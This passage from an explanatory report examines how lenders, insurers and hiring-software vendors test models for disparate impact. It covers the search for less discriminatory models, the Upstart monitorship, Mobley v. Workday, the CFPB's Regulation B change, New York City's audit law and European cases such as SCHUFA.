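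The rule can also miss proxies for race. When an insurer's price is a simple weighted sum of its inputs, adding race to a regression of price on those inputs changes nothing, as in the home insurance example, even if some inputs are strong proxies. The regulator could reduce this problem by having insurers test what predicts claims. Huang and Hooker note that the US Federal Trade Commission did this in 2007 when it examined whether credit-based scores stood in for race in models of car insurance claims. Colorado's draft never compares prices with deaths or claims, so it cannot establish whether a group pays more than its risk justifies.

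Colorado has not adopted the test. The Colorado Division of Insurance's *Revised Bulletin No. B-10.004* (2025) excused life insurers from describing their testing in the reports due in December 2024 and December 2025, because no testing rule existed yet. The Division expected later reports to include the description, but it reissued the bulletin on 10 June 2026 without an end date for the waiver. According to ResourcePro's *Colorado Amended Bulletin B-10.004*, the waiver now covers life, car and health insurers until the state adopts testing rules. The other requirements of the state's insurance regulation still apply.

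New York's insurance regulator took a more flexible approach. In proposed guidance of January 2024, it asked insurers to identify the variables that cause differences between groups and show that these variables do not serve as unlawful proxies. It listed several measures, including the adverse impact ratio and the standardised mean difference. Huang and Hooker point out that it did not specify whether insurers should calculate these before or after accounting for legitimate risk factors. The same prices could therefore pass or fail, depending on which method the insurer chose.

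### Discrimination in handling claims

An insurer can charge fair prices and still treat customers unequally when they make a claim. In Huskey v. State Farm, a lawsuit filed in Illinois in 2022, Black homeowners allege that the company's automated fraud screening subjects their claims to more scrutiny and delay than white homeowners' claims. In 2023, a federal judge allowed part of the case to proceed under the Fair Housing Act, without deciding whether the allegations were true.

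Unequal claims handling can also distort tests of prices. Suppose that members of two groups each pay $1,000 in premiums and have valid claims averaging $600, but the insurer pays members of one group an average of only $500. That group's loss ratio is 50% instead of 60%, so an auditor may conclude that its premiums are too high when the insurer is actually underpaying its claims. If the insurer then bases new prices on the claims it paid, the group's premium falls to $833 and its loss ratio rises to 60%, the same as the other group's. The prices now pass the test, although the insurer is still underpaying the group's claims. To detect this, an auditor would have to compare how long the insurer took, what documents it requested and how much it paid on similar claims from each group.

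## Searching for a less discriminatory model

A lender or employer that finds a disparity can look for a less discriminatory alternative, which is another model that serves the same purpose about as well with a smaller disparity. Such models often exist because two equally accurate models can make mistakes about different people. Researchers call this model multiplicity.

The invented lender's model makes 320 mistakes on its 2,000 applicants. Another model could make the same number of each kind of mistake but distribute them differently:

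| | Original, group A | Original, group B | Alternative, group A | Alternative, group B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Would repay, rejected | 80 | 60 | 100 | 40 |
| Would default, approved | 60 | 120 | 40 | 140 |
| All approved | 780 | 660 | 740 | 700 |

Each model is 84% accurate and approves 1,440 people, of whom 180 default. If all the loans are alike, the lender earns the same from either. The alternative raises the adverse impact ratio from 0.846 to 0.946, but it turns away another 20 reliable applicants from group A and no longer meets equalised odds.

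When two models are equally accurate, an analyst who looks only at accuracy has no reason to prefer the less discriminatory one. *Statistical Guarantees in the Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2025) found that models trained on the same public data varied widely in disparate impact, while the best and worst usually differed by less than 5% in accuracy. The main exception was random forests trained on mortgage data, where choosing the least disparate model might reduce accuracy by about 5%. Lenders have far more data than this study used, so their results could differ.

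### Ways to search

The simplest method is to remove one input at a time, retrain the model on all the others, and record its accuracy and adverse impact ratio. If an input adds little accuracy but a lot of disparity, the lender can drop it. As with the German loans, this can fail when inputs overlap.

A broader search varies the combination of inputs and the settings that control training, such as the maximum depth of a decision tree. Forty inputs allow about a trillion combinations, so software can try only some of them. The lender trains thousands of candidates, discards any that perform more than 1% or 2% worse than the original, and chooses the remaining model with the smallest disparity. Samad and colleagues suggest comparing different types of model as well, such as logistic regressions and random forests, which takes less work than fine-tuning many versions of one type.

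A developer can also add a penalty for disparity during training. The training procedure then minimises

prediction error + λ × disparity

where λ sets the weight given to disparity. Suppose one version of a model has an error rate of 16% and a 12-point gap in approval rates, and another has an error rate of 16.4% and a 7-point gap. With λ at 0.05, the totals are 16.6 and 16.75, so training favours the first version. With λ at 0.1, they are 17.2 and 17.1, so it favours the second.

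Developers need the protected attribute of past applicants to use this method, but the finished model can assess new applicants without it. The developer must be able to change the training procedure, and a penalty designed for one type of model may not work for another. Samad and colleagues report that a related technique, distribution matching, reduced racial disparities in mortgage approvals by 13% and borrowing costs for Black and Hispanic applicants by 20%, with no loss of accuracy.

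Suppose that the invented lender tries all of these methods:

| Candidate | Accuracy | Adverse impact ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 84.0% | 0.85 |
| One input removed | 83.9% | 0.86 |
| New combination of inputs | 83.4% | 0.91 |
| New settings | 83.0% | 0.88 |
| New inputs and settings | 82.3% | 0.93 |
| Disparity penalty | 80.5% | 0.98 |

If the lender accepts no loss of accuracy, it keeps the original model. If it accepts a loss of up to 1 percentage point, it chooses the model with the new combination of inputs. If it accepts up to 2 points, it chooses the model with both the new inputs and the new settings. The model with only the new settings is never the best choice, because the model with only the new inputs is more accurate and has a smaller disparity.

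### Whether the gains last

A candidate model may have the smallest measured disparity only by chance. Suppose that 100 models all have a true adverse impact ratio of 0.85, and that each measurement has an independent random error with a standard deviation of 0.02. The highest measured ratio will be about 0.90 on average, but that model's ratio will tend to be about 0.85 among new applicants.

*What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?* (Laufer, Raghavan and Barocas, 2024) gives an extreme example of a rule that looks good only on existing data. The rule approves exactly the people in the lender's old records who repaid, plus everyone who has applied since. It is perfectly accurate on the old records and has no disparity among the later applicants, but it is useless to a lender. The paper therefore proposes that a model should count as a less discriminatory alternative only if it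 is "reasonably projected" to be at least as accurate as the original and significantly less disparate.

Researchers tested a simple search by training 10,000 versions of each model, either on random samples of the training data or with different random starting points. They repeatedly drew samples of up to 100 versions, chose the version in each sample with the smallest disparity on a second set of records, and checked it on a third set.

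On a dataset for predicting who earns over $50,000 a year, the chosen decision tree had a gap in selection rates 4.5 percentage points smaller than the average candidate's. For random forests, the gap shrank by 1 point or less, and performance improved slightly. For logistic regression, it shrank by 1.7 points, but performance fell. On a much smaller German credit dataset, where the gap was already tiny, the search produced no statistically significant reduction.

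Even a successful search often missed the best candidate. For random forests on the income data, the chosen version turned out on the third set of records to be the least disparate of the 100 only 30% to 37% of the time. A firm searching in good faith can therefore reject a model that later proves less discriminatory, and Laufer and colleagues warn against punishing firms for this. They argue that a court deciding whether a firm did wrong should rely on the data available before the firm began using the model. Later data are more useful for choosing the firm's next model.

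Differences in base rates also limit what a search can achieve. A perfect model would approve 800 people from the invented lender's group A and 600 from group B. Equalising those numbers would take at least 200 mistakes, so no model with equal approval rates could be more than 90% accurate. The lender's model is 84% accurate, so this limit does not rule out an equally accurate model with no disparity. Laufer and colleagues proved a general version of this result and concluded that the limit matters only for extremely accurate models. A lender may still lack the information needed to build the fairer model.

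They also proved that finding the least discriminatory model is NP-hard, meaning no known method can do it efficiently in every case. But a firm with full information about its applicant population could efficiently find a close approximation.

### What lenders do

In their interviews, Black and colleagues found that every regulated lender had a procedure for testing models, but the procedures varied widely. Lenders mostly tested credit models for race and sex, although the law also protects other groups. One lender compared each group's predicted default rate with its past default rate, and considered a model low-risk if it did not widen the existing gap. This check would not reveal bias in the past records. Another lender often skipped statistical tests if a model used only ordinary credit data.

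Most interviewees said they reduced disparities mainly by removing one input at a time. Several considered this outdated for complex models. A few described searching through thousands of candidate models. Lenders also have to consider many groups at once, and a change that helps one group can hurt another.

To keep race and sex out of their models, many lenders do not let modellers see demographic data and have a separate team do the testing. At some firms, modellers could not see the test results either, so the testers told them to change a model without saying what was wrong with it. One engineer said they left their company partly because of this separation. Some firms have begun to let modellers do some of the testing. At one, modellers can use a tool that estimates disparities without showing anyone's race, but the firm limits the number of runs so that modellers cannot work out the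 demographic data by trial and error.

Testers and modellers often argue over how much accuracy a lender should give up for a fairer model. Some firms accept no loss. One interviewee had heard modellers argue that a change of 0.000001 in the AUC was meaningful. Interviewees pointed out that some of the same firms let a model's performance fall by 2.5% or 5% over time before retraining it. A firm that considers such a loss harmless in normal use can't easily explain why a smaller one should rule out a fairer model.

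Business executives decide whether to adopt an alternative model. The fair lending team advises them, but they can reject an alternative as too costly and accept the legal risk. Interviewees said regulators' examinations motivated their work more than lawsuits did. The interviews did not include small lenders or state regulators. They also took place before the CFPB dropped disparate impact from its credit rules, so practices may have changed.

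### The Upstart monitorship

Upstart, an online lending platform, uses borrowers' education as well as ordinary credit data. In 2020, the NAACP Legal Defense Fund and the Student Borrower Protection Center raised concerns that this could disadvantage people of colour. Upstart agreed to independent monitoring by the law firm Relman Colfax. The CFPB also required the company to research less discriminatory models that met its business needs.

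Before the monitoring began, Upstart switched from grouping colleges by their students' average admission test scores to grouping them by graduates' incomes. It also adjusted the figures so that colleges where at least 80% of students belonged to one racial minority had the same average as other colleges.

Relman Colfax's *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network's Lending Model* (2022) found that the adverse impact ratio for Black applicants was below 0.90, its threshold for starting a search for a less discriminatory model. The monitor's team tried many combinations of inputs and settings. To judge whether a candidate model was accurate enough, they estimated how much the original model's average error would vary from one set of data to another. This standard error was 10 points on Upstart's confidential error scale, so they accepted candidate models whose average error was up to 10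 points worse than the original's.

| | Model 2 | Model 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Increase in average error | 4.8 points | 15.3 points |
| Adverse impact ratio for Black applicants | Improved | Improved to at least 0.90 |
| Change in number of loans accepted by applicants | +3.7% | +10.5% |
| Change in expected profit for lenders and investors | −3.6% | −12.2% |

The monitor considered Model 2 a likely alternative but would not have recommended Model 4. Upstart would have earned more in fees with either model, while the banks and investors that funded the loans would have expected lower profits. Those profit estimates assume that the original model's predictions were exactly right. Model 2 was about as good as the original at predicting who would default. Upstart updated its model before the analysis was finished, so the monitor did not recommend adopting Model 2 itself.

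In another test, an alternative model's error was 8.9 points worse than the original's on loans from the training period, but only 0.4 points worse on loans from early 2019. This suggests that a small loss of accuracy during development may not matter much later. But the test used a simplified version of Upstart's model, and the researchers had used some later data to choose the alternative's inputs.

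The monitor and Upstart disagreed about how to compare models. Suppose that analysts test two models on the same five sets of loans:

| Set of loans | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model's error | 80 | 90 | 100 | 110 | 120 | 100 |
| Alternative's error | 84 | 96 | 105 | 114 | 126 | 105 |
| Difference | 4 | 6 | 5 | 4 | 6 | 5 |

The original model's average has a standard error of about 7 points, so the monitor's method would accept the alternative, which is only 5 points worse. Upstart's method directly tests the differences between the two models. The average difference has a standard error of about 0.4 points, so the alternative is clearly less accurate.

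Upstart's method is better for deciding whether one model is more accurate than another, because it removes the variation that affects both. But the monitor's main point was that a difference can be statistically certain and still too small to matter to the business. The monitor's range does not measure business importance directly either, since it would allow a larger loss of accuracy for a model whose errors vary more. A limit on lost profit would address business importance more directly.

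Upstart and its monitor, Relman Colfax, never agreed on how much accuracy the company should give up for a less discriminatory model. In its final report, *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network’s Lending Model* (2024), the monitor warned that a firm that accepts no loss of accuracy will rarely if ever adopt an alternative, because developers have already optimised the original for accuracy. Testing for alternatives could then become "window-dressing". Upstart replied that its business depends on accurate predictions and that the monitor's standard would reduce their accuracy too much.

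Upstart adopted most of the other recommendations. It improved the tests it runs before each update, and it searches for alternative models when a group's adverse impact ratio is below 0.90. It also developed a more advanced method, in which a second model detects disparities and helps correct them during training. Because of the cost, it planned to use this method to reduce disparate impact only when the ratio is below 0.80. The monitor did not verify how well the method works.

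### A legal duty to search

In a US disparate impact case, the plaintiff usually has to show that a less discriminatory alternative exists. In *The Legal Duty to Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms*, Black, Koepke and colleagues (2024) argue that firms should instead have to make a reasonable search for one before they use a model. They argue that equally accurate models with smaller disparities almost always exist, so a firm cannot call its model necessary if a reasonable effort would have found one.

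The firm is also better placed than a rejected applicant to search for a less discriminatory model. It has the data, and its developers already compare many candidate models for accuracy, so measuring disparity as well would often take little extra work. A rejected applicant rarely has the data, money or expertise. Even with Upstart's cooperation, the monitor needed almost two years to identify alternatives to the company's model.

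The proposed duty would require firms to obtain or estimate demographic data, measure disparities, search for alternative models, and have a process for deciding when to adopt one. Larger disparities would justify more expensive searches. Firms could also reconsider what the model is trained to predict. In research on US tax audits, disparities fell, without any new data, when models predicted how much money an audit would recover instead of whether a return was fraudulent.

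Black and colleagues acknowledge that a search may not produce a large improvement, and that some models should not be used at all. They also suggest that a rejected candidate model could be evidence that a firm knew of a better one. This could conflict with the findings of Laufer and colleagues, because a model that looks better in hindsight may not have looked better when the firm rejected it. A court would need to know what the firm's tests showed at the time. Upstart's experience suggests that a duty to search would achieve little without a standard for how much accuracy a firm should give up.

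### Whether the search itself discriminates

Many lenders fear that using race to reduce disparities is disparate treatment. The invented lender's alternative model would reject 20 additional reliable applicants from group A, and one of them could argue that the lender changed its model because of race. The Justice Department raised a similar objection to race-conscious decisions in its opinion against the Uniform Guidelines.

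Black and colleagues reply that choosing between models is not a decision about an individual based on race, because the chosen model applies the same rule to everyone and does not use the applicant's race. They contrast this with the college admissions ruled unlawful by the Supreme Court in *Students for Fair Admissions v. Harvard*, where race could decide whether an individual applicant got a place. That case also concerned the Constitution's Equal Protection Clause, which does not directly apply to private firms. Civil rights statutes already require these firms to avoid unnecessary disparate impacts.

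This reply is strongest when a firm trains its models without demographic data and uses the data only to compare the finished models. Some lenders' legal teams have approved such searches. Black and colleagues accept that training a model to equalise selection rates may raise legal concerns, since race then influences the model's weights. The distinction between training and comparison becomes less clear when software tests thousands of models and uses the measured disparities to decide what to try next, because racial data then guide the model's design even though no individual's race is an input.

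## From a measured disparity to legal liability

A disparity in a model's decisions is not illegal in itself. In a US disparate-impact case, the plaintiff must first show that an identified practice causes the disparity. The defendant can then justify the practice as a business need, but the plaintiff can still win by showing that a less discriminatory alternative would meet that need. The Supreme Court introduced the doctrine in 1971 in *Griggs v. Duke Power*, which concerned a company that required a high-school diploma and certain test scores for its better jobs. Congress wrote the burdens of proof for employment cases into law in 1991.

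### The three steps

At the first step, the plaintiff must show a significant disparity, a specific practice or selection criterion, and a causal link between them, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (2025). If the parts of a decision process cannot be analysed separately, Title VII lets the plaintiff treat the whole process as one practice, which helps plaintiffs challenge a model that combines hundreds of inputs.

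Each step calls for different statistics. The invented lender from earlier sections would look like this:

| Step | Who must prove it | Useful statistics | The invented lender |
|---|---|---|---|
| A practice causes a disparity | Plaintiff | Selection rates, adverse impact ratio, significance test | 78% and 66% approved, ratio of 0.846, chi-squared of 35.7 |
| The practice meets a business need | Defendant | AUC, or outcomes at each score | 12.5% of approved and 75% of rejected applicants would default |
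| A less discriminatory alternative exists | Plaintiff | Accuracy and adverse impact ratio of other models | Same accuracy, ratio of 0.946 |

The lender passes the four-fifths rule, but that rule does not bind courts, and a plaintiff could rely on the significance test instead. The lender has a good defense at the second step because its model separates good risks from bad ones, but it would have difficulty defending itself at the third.

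An employer whose model imitates recruiters may find the second step harder, because it needs evidence that the score predicts job performance and not just recruiters' decisions.

The choice of control variables can decide a case before it reaches the second step. A plaintiff challenging the use of a credit score should leave the score out of the controls. Otherwise, the lender may never have to justify using it.

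Under the Age Discrimination in Employment Act, an employer can defend a practice by proving that it was based on a reasonable factor other than age. In *Smith v. City of Jackson* (2005), the Supreme Court explained that this defence does not require the employer to consider less harmful alternatives. A search for a fairer model therefore matters less in an age case than in a race or sex case.

### The claims against Workday

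*Mobley v. Workday* is the main US test of how this procedure applies to hiring software. Workday runs application platforms for employers and sells tools that assess candidates. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with anxiety and depression, sued the company in February 2023. He alleges that he applied for more than 100 jobs through its platform and that every employer rejected him. He sent one application at 12:55 a.m. and received a rejection less than an hour later. His résumé listed his 1995 degree from Morehouse, a historically Black college, so it contained clues to his race and age.

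The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* (2024) sets out Mobley's allegations of disparate impact by race, age and disability, and of intentional discrimination by race and age. Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* (2025) reports that Judge Rita Lin dismissed the intentional discrimination claims and let the case go forward mostly on disparate impact.

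Workday argued that the law did not cover it because it was only a software vendor. The federal employment statutes apply to employers and employment agencies, but they define "employer" to include an employer's agents. Lin held that a vendor can be liable as an agent if employers delegate to it a function they traditionally perform themselves, such as rejecting applicants. She rejected the theory that Workday was an employment agency, since Mobley had not adequately alleged that it finds workers for employers.

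At the hearing, Lin asked about a hypothetical vendor that secretly designs its tool to screen out graduates of historically Black colleges. Workday's lawyer accepted that an employer would be liable for intentional discrimination only if it knew. If vendors could not be liable as agents, it seemed that nobody would be liable in such a case. Lin also saw no reason to treat software differently from a human contractor, because courts had looked at which function an employer delegated, not how the agent carried it out.

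The ruling would not apply to every vendor. Lin distinguished software that applies an employer's own criteria "in a rote way" from software that takes part in the decision by recommending some candidates and rejecting others. At that stage, she had to assume that Mobley's factual allegations were true.

### The rulings since 2025

In May 2025, Lin preliminarily certified a nationwide collective for the age claim, covering people aged 40 and over who had applied through Workday since 24 September 2020. In a collective action, each person has to opt in. Preliminary certification requires little more than plausible allegations, and it only allows a court-approved notice inviting people to join.

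Workday objected that its customers could switch the tools off or ignore them, and that applicants' qualifications varied. Lin replied that whether the system has a disparate impact on people over 40 is a question common to all the applicants.

Workday next argued that the age discrimination law does not let job applicants bring disparate-impact claims, as two federal appeals courts have held. Lin disagreed on 6 March 2026, according to HR Dive (2026). She found persuasive the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission's longstanding view that the law covers applicants. She dismissed some claims under California law and one plaintiff's physical disability claim, but allowed the plaintiffs to amend them.

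They did so, and in June Lin let both kinds of claim proceed. *Workday AI bias case moves forward, putting HR hiring tools on notice* (Sellers, 2026) reports that California law can apply to applicants outside the state because Workday allegedly directed its conduct from its headquarters there. In the disability claim, the plaintiffs allege that the software uses proxies such as gaps in employment history. Lin dismissed a claim about Asian American applicants on procedural grounds. Lawyers at Duane Morris note that the June decision is not a final ruling on the merits. In July, Lin refused to let Workday appeal the age question early, according to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*.

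BIN 1230's *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action* (2026) reports that the plaintiffs asked the judge on 14 September to certify a class action. They allege that Workday trains its AI on information about employers' existing workforces, a practice that could reproduce past bias. Workday disputes this and denies wrongdoing.

On 10 November, Workday opposed class certification and asked Judge Lin to decertify the age-discrimination collective, which more than 15,000 people had joined. Lin will hear both matters on 9 March 2027.

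### What the plaintiffs have yet to prove

No court has found that Workday's tools disadvantage any group. The rulings so far concern what the plaintiffs may try to prove and whom they may sue.

Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarises the company's November filings, which dispute each part of the plaintiffs' first step. Workday says that the plaintiffs' expert declined to give an opinion on causation and did not analyse age, because the data the parties exchanged do not include it. It also says there is no evidence that its AI ever assessed most of the people in the collective. Two companies built the three challenged features and trained them on different data, and each employer decides whether to switch them on.

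Causation is difficult because the employer makes the next decision. One of the features, Candidate Skills Match, labels an applicant's fit for a job as "strong", "good", "fair" or "low". Suppose that 50% of younger applicants and 40% of older ones get one of the top two labels, and that recruiters interview 20% of people with those labels and 5% of everyone else:

younger applicants: 0.5 × 20% + 0.5 × 5% = 12.5%

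older applicants: 0.4 × 20% + 0.6 × 5% = 11%

The adverse impact ratio is 0.80 for the labels but 0.88 for the interviews. The interview ratio would be 1 if recruiters ignored the labels and interviewed 10% of everybody, and 0.80 if they interviewed only people with the top labels. The same software can therefore cause different disparities at different employers, which supports Workday's argument that a court would have to examine each job separately. The plaintiffs' best reply is that the labels themselves put older applicants at a disadvantage, and Lin accepted a version of this argument in 2025.

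Workday also points out that the plaintiffs describe the same outcomes, rejection or silence, from 112 employers that used a challenged feature and nearly 500 that did not. This is weak evidence that the features made no difference. People who join such a lawsuit have usually had many rejections, so their experiences do not show how often applicants in general are rejected. A better test would compare older and younger applicants' chances at the same employers before and after those employers turned a feature on. An expert without dates of birth could estimate age from graduation years, though the estimates could be wrong.

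### The federal retreat

On 23 April 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14281, which directs federal agencies to eliminate disparate impact from their guidance, regulations and enforcement. The order cannot repeal a statute, but agencies can stop bringing disparate-impact cases.

The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission supported Mobley in 2024, citing its own guidance on assessing the adverse impact of hiring algorithms. It later deleted that guidance. In September 2025, the Associated Press reported that by the end of the month the commission would close all pending complaints that relied only on disparate impact. Workers can still sue, but they have to pay for lawyers and experts and obtain the employer's data themselves.

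The Federal Trade Commission ended its disparate-impact enforcement in August 2026, according to *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact* (Berry, 2026). The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) went further and changed the text of its credit rules.

### The dispute over the credit rule

Since 1977, Regulation B had stated that Congress intended an "effects test" to apply to credit. Under this test, a neutral practice with a disparate effect could be illegal unless it met a legitimate business need that the lender could not reasonably meet as well by means with a less disparate effect. The CFPB's new rule, in force since 21 July 2026, states that the Equal Credit Opportunity Act does not provide for this test.

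The bureau bases its argument on the wording of the statutes. Husch Blackwell's *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul*, a law firm's summary, explains that the Supreme Court recognised disparate impact under the housing and age discrimination laws because they contain phrases about effects, such as "otherwise adversely affect". The credit law prohibits discrimination "on the basis of" protected traits, which the bureau reads as referring to the lender's intent. The bureau also says the legislative history behind the 1977 rule cannot override the text.

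The National Consumer Law Center, an advocacy group, replies in *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B* that Congress modelled the credit law on Title VII with *Griggs* in mind. A Senate report documents this intention. Congress also amended the credit law several times over the following decades without ending disparate-impact claims.

The opponents have the stronger case on history, but the bureau probably has the stronger one on the text. Both Title VII and the credit law use "on the basis of" or similar words, but only Title VII also contains the phrase about adverse effects. A federal appeals court noted this difference in *Garcia v. Johanns* without deciding the question. In American Banker's *CFPB finalizes new ECOA rule in major fair lending pivot*, Elena Babinecz, a former fair lending official at the bureau, said the bureau has a strong argument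 given the current Supreme Court's focus on statutory language.

Courts will make the final decision on whether the credit law allows disparate-impact claims. Since the Supreme Court's *Loper Bright* ruling in 2024, judges no longer have to defer to an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous law. Borrowers can therefore still bring these claims, but they have to persuade a judge that the bureau is wrong. Husch Blackwell notes that no appeals court has definitively ruled out such claims or clearly confirmed them in all contexts.

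Two lawsuits challenge the rule. The National Fair Housing Alliance sued in Washington, D.C., arguing that the rule conflicts with the law and that the bureau gave the public only 32 days to comment. It did not ask the court to suspend the rule in the meantime. The National Urban League and a Massachusetts association of community developers filed the second lawsuit in Massachusetts on 29 October 2026 (Rouzer, 2026, *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*).

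Under the new rule, a lender still breaks the law if it intentionally uses a neutral variable as a proxy to favour or disfavour a group. The rule does not cover proxies that a model picks up without anyone intending it.

Lenders might keep testing. The rule still lets them monitor outcomes by group, and claims under the credit law can cover conduct up to five years old, so a later administration could revive enforcement. But lenders' staff said federal examinations motivate their testing more than lawsuits do, and examiners no longer look for disparate impact in the same way.

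### What remains under housing and state law

Lenders still face federal disparate-impact claims under the Fair Housing Act over mortgages, home equity loans and home repair loans. The Supreme Court upheld such claims in *Inclusive Communities* in 2015 but required plaintiffs to identify a policy that causes the disparity, so a gap in approval rates alone would not be enough. The US housing department proposed in January 2026 to repeal its disparate-impact regulation, but that would not overturn the Court's decision.

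For credit cards, car loans and personal loans, plaintiffs depend more on state law. NCLC lists California, Illinois, Massachusetts, New Jersey and New York as states with strong statutes. State courts do not have to follow the bureau's reading of federal law. Massachusetts reached its settlement with Earnest after the executive order.

In December 2025, New Jersey adopted detailed disparate-impact rules covering lending, housing and employment, including automated hiring tools. The Mortgage Bankers Association sued to block them in September 2026, arguing that they push lenders towards race-conscious choices that federal law forbids (Romero, 2026, *Mortgage Bankers Association sues to block New Jersey's new disparate-impact rule*). The court has not yet ruled on this argument. Lenders raise the same objection to searching for less discriminatory models.

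Since 1 January 2026, Illinois has prohibited employers from using AI that has the effect of discriminating against protected groups, or from using zip codes as a proxy for those groups. Employers there must also tell workers and applicants when they use AI for decisions such as hiring. Since October 2026, employers in Connecticut have been unable to use AI as a defence against discrimination claims, according to *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims* (Mills, 2026).

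California's civil rights regulations for automated hiring tools took effect in October 2025. They require employers to keep the relevant data for four years, and they make evidence of bias testing, or the lack of it, relevant to a discrimination claim. An employer that tests its model and acts on the results is therefore in a better position in court than one that doesn't test.

### New York City's mandatory audits

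New York City went further and made testing compulsory. Under Local Law 144, which the city began enforcing in July 2023, an employer may not use an automated tool to screen candidates for jobs or promotions unless an independent auditor has tested it within the past year. The employer must also publish a summary of the results and notify candidates. Fines can reach $1,500 per violation, and each day can count as a separate violation.

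The auditor calculates adverse impact ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by the two combined. For a tool that produces scores, the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the median for everyone tested. An employer that interviews only the top 5% can therefore publish a ratio that suggests little disparity but doesn't reflect whom it selects for interviews.

The law does not set a minimum ratio, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.5 and keep using the tool, although the published figure might help a plaintiff. The audit also leaves out age and disability, so it would not have tested two of the main claims against Workday.

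Auditors can also pool data from several employers, which can hide a disparity. Suppose that 500 people from each of two groups apply to each of two employers:

| | Group A advanced | Group B advanced | Adverse impact ratio for group B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employer 1 | 300 (60%) | 350 (70%) | 1.17 |
| Employer 2 | 200 (40%) | 100 (20%) | 0.50 |
| Both | 500 (50%) | 450 (45%) | 0.90 |

Employer 2 advances members of group B at half the rate of group A, even though the pooled ratio of 0.90 looks acceptable. Sellers describes Stanford University research that found the same problem in practice, in a tool that passed an audit overall while systematically screening out Black applicants.

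Few employers appear to have complied with the law. For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright, Muenster and colleagues had 155 student investigators search the websites of 391 employers. The students found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. The other employers did not necessarily break the law, which covers only tools that replace or substantially assist human judgement. Employers decide for themselves whether their tools qualify, so an outsider cannot tell an employer that has no such tool from one that is ignoring the law.

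Groves and colleagues reached a similar conclusion in *Auditing Work* (2024) after interviewing 16 experts and practitioners. Most companies considered their tools exempt under the law's narrow definition, and auditors struggled to get data from employers and vendors.

In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller published an audit of how the city enforces the law. The city's consumer and worker protection department had found one case of non-compliance among 32 companies. The state's auditors reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential cases. The department mostly waited for complaints, and had received only two in about two years. Staff at the city's 311 helpline failed to direct 75% of the auditors' test calls to the right place. Candidates who do not know that an employer used such a tool also have little reason to complain.

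### New rules in Colorado and California

Colorado passed a general AI law in 2024 that would have required companies to take reasonable care to protect people from algorithmic discrimination. It never took effect. The state repealed and replaced it on 14 May 2026, according to LawFuel's *Colorado’s AI Act Is Dead. Long Live Colorado’s AI Act* (2026). The new law takes effect on 1 January 2027, the same day as California's privacy rules on automated decisions. Zweifel-Keegan (2026), in *A view from DC*, compares the two:

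| | Colorado | California |
|---|---|---|
| Tools covered | Those that materially influence a decision | Those that decide without meaningful human involvement |
| Decisions covered | Include credit, hiring and insurance | Include credit and hiring, but not insurance |
| Organisations covered | Any size, including non-profits | Businesses above certain revenue or data thresholds |
| Main rights | Explanation after an adverse decision, correction of wrong data, human review | Explanation, and either an opt-out or an appeal to a human |

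California makes an exception to its opt-out and appeal requirements for tools that only assess how well a candidate would perform, provided that the tools work and do not unlawfully discriminate. An employer that relies on this exception would need evidence of both.

Colorado's new duties mostly concern notice, explanation and review rather than statistical testing. They could help a rejected applicant find an error in their own file, but not discover that a model approves one group less often than another. If someone proves discrimination under state law, the developer and the company using the tool share liability according to fault, as reported in the Taiwanese news article *科羅拉多州新AI監管法徵意見 聚焦自動化決策技術責任* (葉, 2026). Only the attorney general can enforce the new duties, and until 2030 companies generally have 60 days to correct a violation.

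The details were still unsettled in late 2026. The attorney general's office published interim draft rules on 6 October and said it would focus on "egregious and intentional violations" while companies adapt. Writing on behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce, Crenshaw (2026) objects in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* that this promise does not bind the office, and asks for at least another year. The AI company xAI sued over the earlier law in April 2026. Mills (2026) reports in *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit* that enforcement is suspended, but Zweifel-Keegan, writing six weeks later, still gives 1 January as the deadline. Colorado's draft test for life insurers, a separate measure, is not in force.

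### European law

Indirect discrimination in European equality law closely resembles disparate impact. A neutral rule that puts a protected group at a particular disadvantage is illegal unless it serves a legitimate aim by appropriate and necessary means. The necessity requirement serves much the same purpose as the search for a less discriminatory alternative.

The EU's AI Act adds duties that apply before anyone complains. Its high-risk category includes systems that screen job candidates, assess people's creditworthiness, or assess risk and set prices for life and health insurance. It does not include systems for car or home insurance. Developers of high-risk systems must check their data for biases that could lead to discrimination, document how the system works and make human oversight possible. The Act does not set a maximum disparity. These duties were due to start on 2 August 2026,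 but an amendment adopted that year postponed them to 2 December 2027.

Data protection law already applies to credit scores. A lender refused a woman a loan after receiving her score from SCHUFA, Germany's largest credit bureau. SCHUFA would not tell her how it weighted her data because it considered the method a trade secret, and it argued that it only produced the score while the lender made the decision. In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Such decisions are illegal unless an exception applies, such as explicit consent, and people generally have the right to contest them and ask for human intervention.

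The Court's reasoning resembles Lin's in the Workday case. If only the lender were responsible, the applicant could not get an explanation, because the lender does not know how the bureau calculated the score. But the judgment was about automated decisions and access to information, not discrimination. It helps an applicant challenge an individual score and does not require anyone to compare groups.

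In March 2018, Finland's National Non-Discrimination and Equality Tribunal ruled against Svea Ekonomi, a credit company that had refused a man credit for building materials he wanted to buy online. The company's model scored applicants on their sex, age, first language and place of residence, based on how often people in each category had failed to pay their debts. Men scored lower than women, and Finnish speakers lower than Swedish speakers. The company acknowledged that it would have approved him if he had been a woman or a Swedish speaker.

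The man had no record of missed payments, and the company had not looked at his income or finances. The tribunal held that the company had discriminated by judging him on statistics about other people instead of his own ability to pay. It prohibited the practice and threatened a fine of €100,000 if the company continued.

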